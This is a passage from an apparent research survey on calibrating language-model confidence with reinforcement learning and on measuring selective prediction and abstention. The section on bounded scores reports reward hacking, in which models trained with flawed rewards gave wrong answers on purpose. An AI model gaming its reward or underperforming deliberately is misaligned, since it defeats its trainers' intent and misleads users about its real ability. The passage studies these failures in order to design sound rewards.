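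*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports the same overconfidence in three models trained on mathematics. After RLVR, accuracy plus ECE was between 0.94 and 0.99. AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.61 to 0.51 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for Qwen3-8B. RLVR therefore doesn't always make confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but confidence stayed above accuracy in every run.

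### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLVR

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters) on 500 examples of each of two tasks. The tasks were CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the model labels a prompt safe or unsafe. They tested each model on the same task and on a related dataset that it had not trained on. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the token naming its chosen option. The table averages their results over the three models.

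| Test data | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Accuracy: RLVR | ECE: untrained | ECE: fine-tuned | ECE: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 75.0% | 76.3% | 79.8% | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (shifted) | 86.3% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| OpenAI moderation (trained on) | 79.4% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 |
| XSTest (shifted) | 79.8% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 |

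The models trained with RLVR were more accurate than the fine-tuned models but less well calibrated, including on the shifted data. On OpenBookQA, the two 8B models had nearly the same expected calibration error (ECE), 0.043 with fine-tuning and 0.049 with RLVR. However, the RLVR model was right 94% of the time there, and at that accuracy any very confident model has a low ECE. The fine-tuned models' ECE was twice as high on XSTest as on the moderation data they were trained on.

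Besides being trained on different signals, the fine-tuned models choose an option immediately, while the RLVR models reason first, which makes the final token nearly certain. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99. RLVR can only make some of a model's own responses more likely than others, so there were almost no calibrated responses for it to reinforce. The comparison therefore doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning would calibrate a model that reasons. Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy keeps the reasoning and adjusts the option's probability directly during reinforcement learning. It lowered ECE by up to 9 points, with about the same accuracy as RLVR.

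### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the model write a confidence $c$ after its answer and includes that number in the reward. With $z$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

An answer given with confidence 1 scores 1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with confidence 0 scores 0.

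Suppose the answer has probability $p$ of being right. The bonus $z$ averages $p$, and the squared error averages $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, as in the analysis of the Brier score. So

$$E[R] = p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

For a given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting $c = p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.25 if the model reports 0.5 and zero if it reports 1, while an answer with an 80% chance has an expected reward of 0.64 if the model reports 0.8.

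### Why the score must be bounded

The reward needs the bonus for correctness. With the squared error alone, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct receives an average reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with confidence 0 is an easier way to reach this maximum than finding an answer that is certain to be right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its Brier score was perfect.

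A fixed bonus cannot repair every proper scoring rule. If RLCR used the log loss instead of the squared error, honest confidence would earn

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A model whose best answer has an even chance of being right would lose 0.19 on average by giving it honestly, and would do better with a deliberate error, which earns 0.

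The general condition comes from asking how the honest reward changes as $p$ rises. Let $\lambda$ be the bonus for a right answer and $S(c, z)$ the penalty on the confidence. The honest reward changes at the rate

$$\lambda - \bigl[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\bigr],$$

because a small change in $c$ has no effect when $c$ is already at its best value. The bracket must therefore never exceed $\lambda$. For the squared error it is $1 - 2p$, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log loss it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

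Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task where the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The model trained with the squared error predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The model trained with the log loss almost always gave an invalid answer with confidence 0. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with the log loss and 62.1% with the squared error.

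Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) refine the condition in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A bounded penalty can still be too heavy. For example, doubling the squared error while keeping the bonus at 1 makes the honest reward $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. An unbounded penalty can be safe if the bonus depends on the confidence. Their example gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, so the honest reward, $p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, always rises with $p$. They also found that models trained with unsafe rewards answered some questions wrongly on purpose on practical datasets.

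### Results on the training domain

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA and on a set of mathematics problems. The RLCR model writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. One comparison is with a second 7B model, a classifier that reads the RLVR model's response and predicts whether it is correct.

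| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

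RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than halved it on mathematics. Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from the reward, since the RLCR model had an ECE of only 0.09 even when it skipped the written analysis. Prompting the RLVR model to write one only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

On mathematics, the classifier matches plain RLCR in calibration and is clearly better at ranking. RLCR catches up only after a warm-up on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. RLCR's main advantage on the training domain is therefore that it doesn't need a second large model to read every response.

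The loss of accuracy was under one point in these runs, but it can be larger. In Lee and Lee's experiments, RLCR was less accurate than RLVR by 0.6 points on Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points on the distilled Llama. RLCR may lose accuracy because it rewards improvement on hard questions less than RLVR does. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.03 under RLCR.

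The gain in calibration also varies. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, ECE was 0.36 with RLVR and still 0.23 with RLCR. Unlike the Qwen2.5 base model, Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

### Confidence values the model rarely writes

Wang and colleagues attribute such weak results to the model's confidence prior, their term for the distribution of confidence values it writes before this training. Nearly all of these values are high. Reinforcement learning gives feedback only on what the model writes, so low values rarely get feedback, even when they would earn a higher reward.

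They made this precise by treating the confidence as a choice among $K$ values. At a given point in a response, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes value $c_i$, $\eta_i$ the logit (the raw score that the model converts into $\pi_i$), $u_i$ the expected reward for writing $c_i$, and $J$ the average reward over all the values. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

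Training pushes the model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. The gradient for 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model wrote the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.106, roughly 25 times as large.

In training runs with RLCR and two similar methods, Wang and colleagues found that the model gave, on average, fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values across eight responses to the same question. ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from above 0.70 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The models had mostly learned to lower their usual confidence values, largely regardless of whether an answer was wrong. RLCR did better on test benchmarks, where it raised average AUROC on mathematics from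 0.72 to 0.82. The training batches excluded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which probably made it harder to rank correct answers above wrong ones during training. Even on the test benchmarks, the RLCR model's confidence fell too little on harder questions. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

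### CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised fine-tuning stage that spreads out the model's confidence values before reinforcement learning.

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question, mark them, and compute the question's success rate $q_x$. For 36,915 mathematics questions this took about 1.85 million responses.
2. Replace the confidence in response $i$ with the target $c_i^* = \lambda q_x + (1-\lambda) z_i$, where $z_i$ is the response's correctness and $\lambda$ is 0.5.
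3. Select the same number of responses for every target value. Without this step 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Fine-tune the model on the selected responses. Correct responses teach the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. Wrong ones teach only the confidence, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate their mistakes.

If the model solves a question in 20 of its 50 attempts, $q_x$ is 0.4, and the targets are 0.7 for correct responses and 0.2 for wrong ones. The average target over all 50 attempts is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the success rate. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so under any strictly proper scoring rule the best single confidence for a question is its success rate. With $\lambda = 1$, every response to a question would have the same target, and the model could not learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With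 $\lambda = 0$, the targets would be the raw labels, which are much noisier.

Because CalibSFT uses equal numbers of examples for every confidence target, the model is trained on far more low targets than its error rate on easy questions justifies. After CalibSFT alone, Qwen3-8B was right on 94.6% of GSM8K but so underconfident that its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Reinforcement learning with RLCR then brought ECE back to 0.03, so CalibSFT is useful mainly as a starting point.

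Wang and colleagues applied CalibSFT before five methods of confidence training. Four of the methods reward the answer and the confidence together, while ReDoubt first trains the answers with RLVR and then trains only the confidence. The table shows the results without and with CalibSFT, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
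| RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.144 → 0.128 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.155 → 0.129 |
| CoCA | 63.6% → 65.1% | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.163 → 0.161 |
| DCPO | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.147 → 0.128 |
| C3RL | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.254 → 0.159 |

Ranking improved by 4 to 11 points for every method, as the explanation predicts. ECE fell less evenly, with most of the reduction on hard benchmarks. For DCPO, it fell from 0.291 to 0.088 on MinervaMath but rose from 0.065 to 0.078 on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues also found gains on question-answering data outside the training domain, and used the scores to certify error rates and route questions between models. The approach requires a lot of sampling. It uses 1.85 million responses, over 20 times the 82,000 used in the reinforcement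 learning stage.

### Training a probability instead of a written number

CREDO, which Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoids the problem by not having the model write a number. They argue that sampling a number as text has two drawbacks. Random variation in the number adds its variance to the expected squared error. Sampling is also not differentiable, so the calibration error can influence the model only as part of a reward, not through a direct gradient.

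CREDO reserves two tokens, $H$ and $L$, for high and low confidence. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the confidence is the relative probability of the two as the next token,

$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}.$$

This number varies continuously. Training minimizes $-\mathcal{J} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$, where $\mathcal{J}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, $\alpha$ is a weight, and

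$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - t_i)^2, \qquad t_i = \tfrac{1}{2}z_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{z}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $\bar{z}$ is the share of correct answers among the eight responses to the question. The target has the same form as CalibSFT's, but CREDO recomputes it during training. Each response now pushes $c$ towards its target, even if the model would hardly ever have written a number like the target. CREDO also gives more weight in training to responses whose outcome is far from the stated confidence, such as confident mistakes. In one run on mathematics, accuracy was 75.3% with this weighting and 72.1% without it.

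Fan and colleagues compared CREDO with three other ways of training Qwen3-8B. They measured abstention by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To compute AURC, one sorts the $n$ answers by confidence, finds the error rate $e_k$ among the $k$ most confident, and averages,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k.$$

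Lower is better. The last column counts the distinct thresholds that a user could set.

| Method | Mathematics: AURC | Accuracy at 80% coverage | Code: AURC | Accuracy at 80% coverage | Thresholds (mathematics, code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR (GRPO) | 0.079 | 91.5% | 0.215 | 65.2% | 21, 17 |
| RLCR | 0.059 | 91.0% | 0.214 | 60.8% | 15, 12 |
| DCPO | 0.050 | 94.1% | 0.213 | 67.9% | 22, 10 |
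| CREDO | 0.026 | 96.2% | 0.168 | 68.6% | 372, 932 |

CREDO's lead comes partly from its higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors has a lower AURC even with the same quality of ranking. Its ranking is also better, with an AUROC of 0.933 in the same mathematics run, compared with averages over three runs of 0.831 for RLCR and 0.848 for DCPO. On code, CREDO's lead over DCPO at 80% coverage is too small to distinguish from chance.

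The other models' digit probabilities already contained some of this information. Fan and colleagues replaced each written confidence score with an average over the possible digits, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. For the model trained with plain RLVR, this raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training. The ECE only fell from 0.199 to 0.192, so the new scores were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones but were still poorly calibrated.

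### Training the decision itself

CREDO adds a separate output for confidence. On multiple-choice questions the model already has a distribution over the options, which determines both what it answers and how sure it appears. Gao and colleagues train that distribution directly, in a method they call Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization (PRDO). For each question $x$ the model writes four chains of reasoning, $r_1$ to $r_4$. After each one, PRDO reads the vector $u_i$ of probabilities for the options and minimizes

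$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bigl(2u_{i,y} - \lVert u_i\rVert^2\bigr) + \lambda D,$$

where $u_{i,y}$ is the probability of the correct option and $D$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The expression in brackets is a Brier score for several options, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The chains of reasoning receive no reward of their own.

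Without the term $\lVert u_i\rVert^2$, the score would be linear in the probabilities and would favour certainty, as RLVR does. Gao and colleagues trained models on that linear version as a control, and those models were worse at ranking errors in three of four cases. They also score each chain's distribution separately instead of scoring the average of the four. Four poor distributions can average to a good one if their errors cancel, but a system that writes only one chain cannot use that average.

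Gao and colleagues compared PRDO with RLVR, given the same training budget, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They used four models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The RLVR models gave a confidence of at least 0.99 to between 61% and 69% of their wrong answers, while the PRDO models did so for about 1% or less. The researchers then applied temperature scaling to every model, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on labelled questions to correct the general level of confidence. At an error rate of 20%, PRDO answered between 12.3 and 38.2 percentage points more of the questions than RLVR. The thresholds for this comparison were chosen using the test labels, so the figures measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a user could not count on the same results in advance.

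PRDO also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 2.6 to 4.1 points. When Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether proposed answers to GSM8K problems were correct, PRDO improved the ranking but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Comparisons with RLCR and CREDO favoured PRDO on MMLU-Pro and were mixed on the judging task, though Gao and colleagues had not tuned their version of CREDO. The MMLU-Pro models were limited to 256 tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 2,048, PRDO kept its advantage over RLVR, but the PRDO models reached the limit more often, so it is unclear how well the method works with long reasoning.

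*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), trains models directly for abstention. Its method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), uses AURC as the training objective. A model can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers. The paper reports a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than several baselines, on both the training tasks and new ones. But this objective does not reward calibration, because AURC depends only on the order of the scores. Tan and colleagues likewise note that a reward based on AURC is not a proper scoring rule. Users would have to recalibrate such a model's scores before reading them as probabilities.

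## Abstaining on uncertain answers: method, measures and results

Selective prediction, also called prediction with a reject option, is older than language models and much older than the methods now used to train models for it.

### From character recognition to language models

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the reject option to C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on machines that recognize printed characters. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) credits Chow's 1970 paper with the version in which each rejection has a stated penalty. It credits a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener with the curve that plots errors against the share of cases answered.

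Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the method to deep networks. They didn't assign penalties to errors and rejections because people often can't say how large those penalties should be, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. Their confidence score was the highest probability the network gave to any class. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, this score let a network answer 60% of the cases with a 10% error rate. A score that takes more computation, obtained by running the network many times with random parts switched off, gave an error rate of more than 20% when answering the same share of cases.

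The simple score also worked well on language tasks. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared it with several more elaborate methods on 17 datasets, using the small language model BERT. None of them consistently beat it, even though some needed extra labelled data or repeated runs. Reasoning models have no equally good default, because their token probabilities only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones.

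### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

A selective predictor has two parts: a model that produces an answer and a rule that decides whether to release it. With $N$ answers, confidence scores $c_i$ and correctness $z_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the usual rule releases answer $i$ if $c_i \ge \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. Coverage is then

$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau],$$

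and selective risk is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i (1 - z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}.$$

Lowering the threshold releases more answers. The risk-coverage curve plots $R$ against $\phi$ as the threshold falls, and at full coverage $R$ equals the model's ordinary error rate. If the scores are informative, the curve is low on the left, where the system releases only its most confident answers.

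Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under this curve, AURC, as a measure of confidence scores. They also noticed that even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because a system that answers everything must eventually release its wrong answers. With a perfect ranking, risk stays at zero until coverage equals the model's accuracy and then climbs. For an error rate $r$ and a large number of answers, the area is

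$$\int_0^{r} \frac{x}{1 - r + x}\,dx = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

Subtracting the perfect ranking's area from the measured one gives the excess AURC, which is zero for a perfect ranking.

### A ten-answer example

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its 4th, 7th, 9th and 10th most confident answers are wrong. For each answer, the third row gives the error rate when the system releases that answer and all the more confident ones.

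| Confidence | .95 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .75 | .70 | .60 | .50 | .40 | .30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Risk so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | .25 | .20 | .17 | .29 | .25 | .33 | .40 |
| Confidence squared | .90 | .81 | .72 | .64 | .56 | .49 | .36 | .25 | .16 | .09 |

Accuracy is 60% on all ten answers, 80% on the top five and 100% on the top three. Averaging the risks over the ten coverage levels gives an AURC of 0.189. If the four wrong answers had the four lowest scores, the risks would be zero for the first six answers, then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, for an AURC of 0.113. The excess AURC is therefore 0.076. A random ranking would have an expected risk of 0.40 at every coverage level, and so an expected AURC of 0.40.

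The risk-coverage curve tests how well confidence scores rank answers, not how well calibrated the scores are. For example, squaring every confidence score keeps the order the same, so every risk in the table, the curve, the AURC and the excess stay the same too. But the average confidence falls from 0.675 to 0.499 while accuracy stays at 60%, so the model goes from overconfident to underconfident on average. Any other strictly increasing change to the scores would also leave the curve unchanged.

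### Where AURC misleads

A mistake near the top of the ranking affects AURC much more than one near the bottom, because it raises the risk at every later point. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* writes AURC as a weighted sum over the errors. With $N$ answers, an error in place $k$ adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

In the example, the error in 4th place adds 0.110, more than half the total, and the error in 10th place adds 0.010. Moving an error from 2nd place to 1st would raise AURC by 0.1, while moving one from 10th to 9th would raise it by 0.011.

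Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. They replace selective risk with the share of all questions for which the system releases a wrong answer, and call the area under the new curve AUGRC. In the example this area is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for a perfect ranking. Each pair in which a wrong answer outranks a right one adds $1/N^2$, or 0.01 here, wherever the pair falls in the ranking. Four of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in this order, which accounts for the difference of 0.04 and gives the AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83. On a benchmark of six image datasets and 13 kinds of confidence score, replacing AURC with AUGRC substantially changed the order of the methods on five of the datasets.

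Traub and colleagues also point out that excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although it was designed not to. A random ranking has an area equal to the error rate, $r$, and subtracting the perfect ranking's area from this gives an excess of $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. That is 0.31 for a model with a 40% error rate and 0.05 for one with a 5% error rate, although both rankings are worthless. Dividing by the random ranking's excess helps. The prediction rejection ratio does this, giving a ranking's improvement over a random one as a share of the improvement that a perfect ranking would achieve. It is the main measure in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. For the ten answers, the ratio is (0.400 − 0.189)/(0.400 − 0.113), or 0.74.

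Ties are another problem, especially for verbalized confidence, since models write only a few distinct values. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, assigns tied answers the risk expected if they were in random order. Without such a rule, the result depends on the order of the data file. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 should have an AURC of 0.30, but if the file lists the right answers first, a program that keeps that order will report about 0.05.

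A model trained to write "I don't know" has one level of coverage and one error rate rather than a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such models with threshold-based systems by adjusting the threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

### What calibration adds

Whoever sets the threshold usually wants a particular coverage or error rate. Reaching a given coverage doesn't require calibrated scores. For the model to answer 80% of questions, they only need to set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores from a sample of unlabelled answers.

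An error rate is harder, because the order of the scores doesn't reveal how many of the released answers are wrong. A developer with labelled answers can measure the error rate at each threshold, whatever the scale of the scores, and can even obtain a guarantee. Without labels, the scores have to supply the estimate, and they can do so only if they are calibrated. If $P(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$ for every $c$, then averaging over the released answers gives

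$$P(Z = 1 \mid C \ge \tau) = E[C \mid C \ge \tau].$$

The expected accuracy of the released answers ($C \ge \tau$) is their average confidence, and the same holds for the withheld answers ($C < \tau$). Someone who will accept a 10% error rate can therefore lower the threshold until the average confidence of the released answers falls to 0.90, without checking any answers.

The table applies this to the ten answers, releasing five of them.

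| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers released | 80% | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five answers withheld | 40% | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The original scores overstate accuracy by 5 points in the first group and 10 in the second, while the squared scores understate it by 7 and 13 points. With a target error rate of 10%, the original scores allow three answers and the squared scores allow only one, even though the top three answers are correct in both cases.

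The estimate for the withheld answers also matters. If someone has to review those answers, the estimate indicates how many will be correct, and so how much of the review could have been avoided.

### The abstention test of BASC

Zollo and colleagues tested BASC-L, their method for learning self-consistency from pairs of answers, on 36 combinations of model and dataset, using ten random splits for each, or 360 trials in all. In each trial they ranked the test answers by confidence and withheld the least confident 5% to 90%. They measured how much more accurate the remaining answers were than the full set, and compared average confidence with accuracy separately for the released and withheld answers.

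Beyond an abstention rate of about 50%, using verbalized confidence to withhold more answers brought almost no further gain in accuracy, probably because many answers tied at the highest confidence value the model wrote. If half of the answers share that value, the system can withhold the other half first, but then it has to choose among equal scores. Withholding some of the tied answers at random does not change the expected accuracy of those that remain.

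The April 2026 version of *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports a larger test, with 100 splits per combination and 3,600 trials. This version's method learned from 100 responses to each preparation question instead of two. The method raised accuracy more than token probabilities or verbalized confidence did at nearly every abstention rate for all three model families (Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek), while the best of the other scores performed unevenly across families.

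The method's clearest advantage was that its average confidence stayed much closer to the actual accuracy than the other scores did, among both released and withheld answers. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) in the later paper indicate how large such gaps between confidence and accuracy can be. When half the answers are withheld, the gaps in the two halves average at most the ECE, and exactly the ECE if the score is overconfident in every bin. The ECE was 8 percentage points for BASC-L, 20 for token probabilities and 27 for verbalized confidence. A user who relied on verbalized confidence to predict the error rate could therefore be badly wrong, even where it ranked the answers tolerably well.

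BASC-L's advantage in ranking is smaller, with an AUROC only slightly higher than the other two scores'. The average gain in accuracy also depends heavily on the harder datasets, because a model that gets 95% of GSM8K right can gain at most 5 points there from abstaining.

### Abstaining before the model reasons

Withholding a finished answer prevents an error but saves no computation, since the model has already written its reasoning. In the April version, Zollo and colleagues also tried a predictor that used only the question and decided whether to abstain before the model wrote anything. Its accuracy gains were comparable to, and often larger than, those of the best rival score, which requires a full response.

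Abstaining on 20% of questions raised the DeepSeek models' accuracy by about 10% and saved about 20% of the computation. If the gain is in percentage points, the models would have been about 40 points less accurate on the withheld questions than on the whole set, so the predictor was identifying questions that were hard for them. Zollo and colleagues tested the DeepSeek models only on mathematics because these models didn't reliably follow the required format on the question-answering datasets.

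Mathematics may be a favourable case for abstention, because a long problem with many conditions looks hard, whereas the wording of a short factual question does not show whether a particular model has learned the fact. *HARISSA* (2026), which describes a system for running language models on local hardware, supports this. A classifier that read only the question predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance) on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on the medical questions of MedQA.

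Probes on the model's hidden states did better after the answer than before it. At the end of the question, the hidden state can reflect how hard the question is and something of what the model knows, but not which answer it will give. In *HARISSA*, removing the check on the finished answer and relying on the question alone made the system less accurate on every task. On MedQA, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 85.2%, and the time taken rose from 33.0 to 55.1 seconds. Screening questions in advance can save computation, but it doesn't fully replace checking the answer.

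### Longer reasoning and selective accuracy

Reasoning models can also respond to doubt by thinking longer. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, studied how this affects abstention. They tested two models with 32 billion parameters, s1-32B and the 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, on the 30 problems of AIME24, a hard mathematics competition.

The researchers tested reasoning lengths from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the limit, they ended its reasoning and made it answer. Every answer was a three-digit number, and the confidence score was the probability the model gave to its digits. The models answered if this score exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

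With a threshold of 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning. With a threshold of 0.95, they answered very few problems after short reasoning but were highly accurate on those. With longer reasoning, they answered more problems and got more right in total, but the accuracy of the answers they gave sometimes fell.

This fall doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse. Suppose a model passes the threshold on four problems after short reasoning and gets all four right, while after long reasoning it passes on 15 and gets 12 right. Its selective accuracy drops from 100% to 80%, although it solves three times as many problems and may still be right on the original four. Jurayj and colleagues warn that accuracies at different coverages are not directly comparable. To check whether more than coverage had changed, they also tracked the confidence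 of individual answers. The average confidence of R1-32B's correct answers rose with longer reasoning, even as the model found more of them.

Part of that rise probably comes from how confidence was measured, since answer tokens become nearly certain once the reasoning has stated a result, right or wrong. A model interrupted after 500 tokens of a hard problem has usually not stated one yet. The score is useful for abstention because correct answers gain more confidence than wrong ones. R1-32B separated the two better than s1-32B.

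When the models had to answer every question, their accuracy improved at about the same rate, so this difference did not show. It appeared when Jurayj and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, took one away for a wrong answer and gave nothing for abstaining. Under that rule, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores, and R1-32B did much better than s1-32B with long reasoning. However, the test had only 30 problems. If a model answers only ten of them, one more error lowers its selective accuracy by 10 percentage points.

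### Reasoning when false alarms must be rare

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that reasoning can hurt performance when a system must make almost no errors of one kind. They tested models on two classification tasks: deciding whether a text is safe or unsafe, and deciding whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with it or contains a hallucination, meaning an unsupported claim. A filter that wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages would drive users away, so they set each model's threshold to keep the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged, at or below 1%. They then measured recall, the share of harmful cases that the model still caught.

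Chegini and colleagues scored each case by the probability the model gave the label "unsafe" or "hallucinated", first without reasoning and then after a written chain of reasoning. The table gives averages over the datasets for each task. Llama-3-8B and Lynx-8B are fine-tuned for the task, while QwQ-32B and R1-32B are general reasoning models. They turned off reasoning in the general models by giving them an empty reasoning section.

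| Model and task | Accuracy: no reasoning | Accuracy: reasoning | Recall at 1%: no reasoning | Recall at 1%: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| R1-32B, safety | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
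| R1-32B, hallucination | 81.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 35.0% |

Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it lowered recall in every row. In the first row, if safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the Llama model without reasoning flags 20.5% of all texts (its coverage), and 2.4% of those flags are wrong (its risk). With reasoning, it flags 7.4% of texts, and 6.8% of those flags are wrong. At this false-positive rate, the reasoning version is therefore worse on both coverage and risk, although it is more accurate overall.

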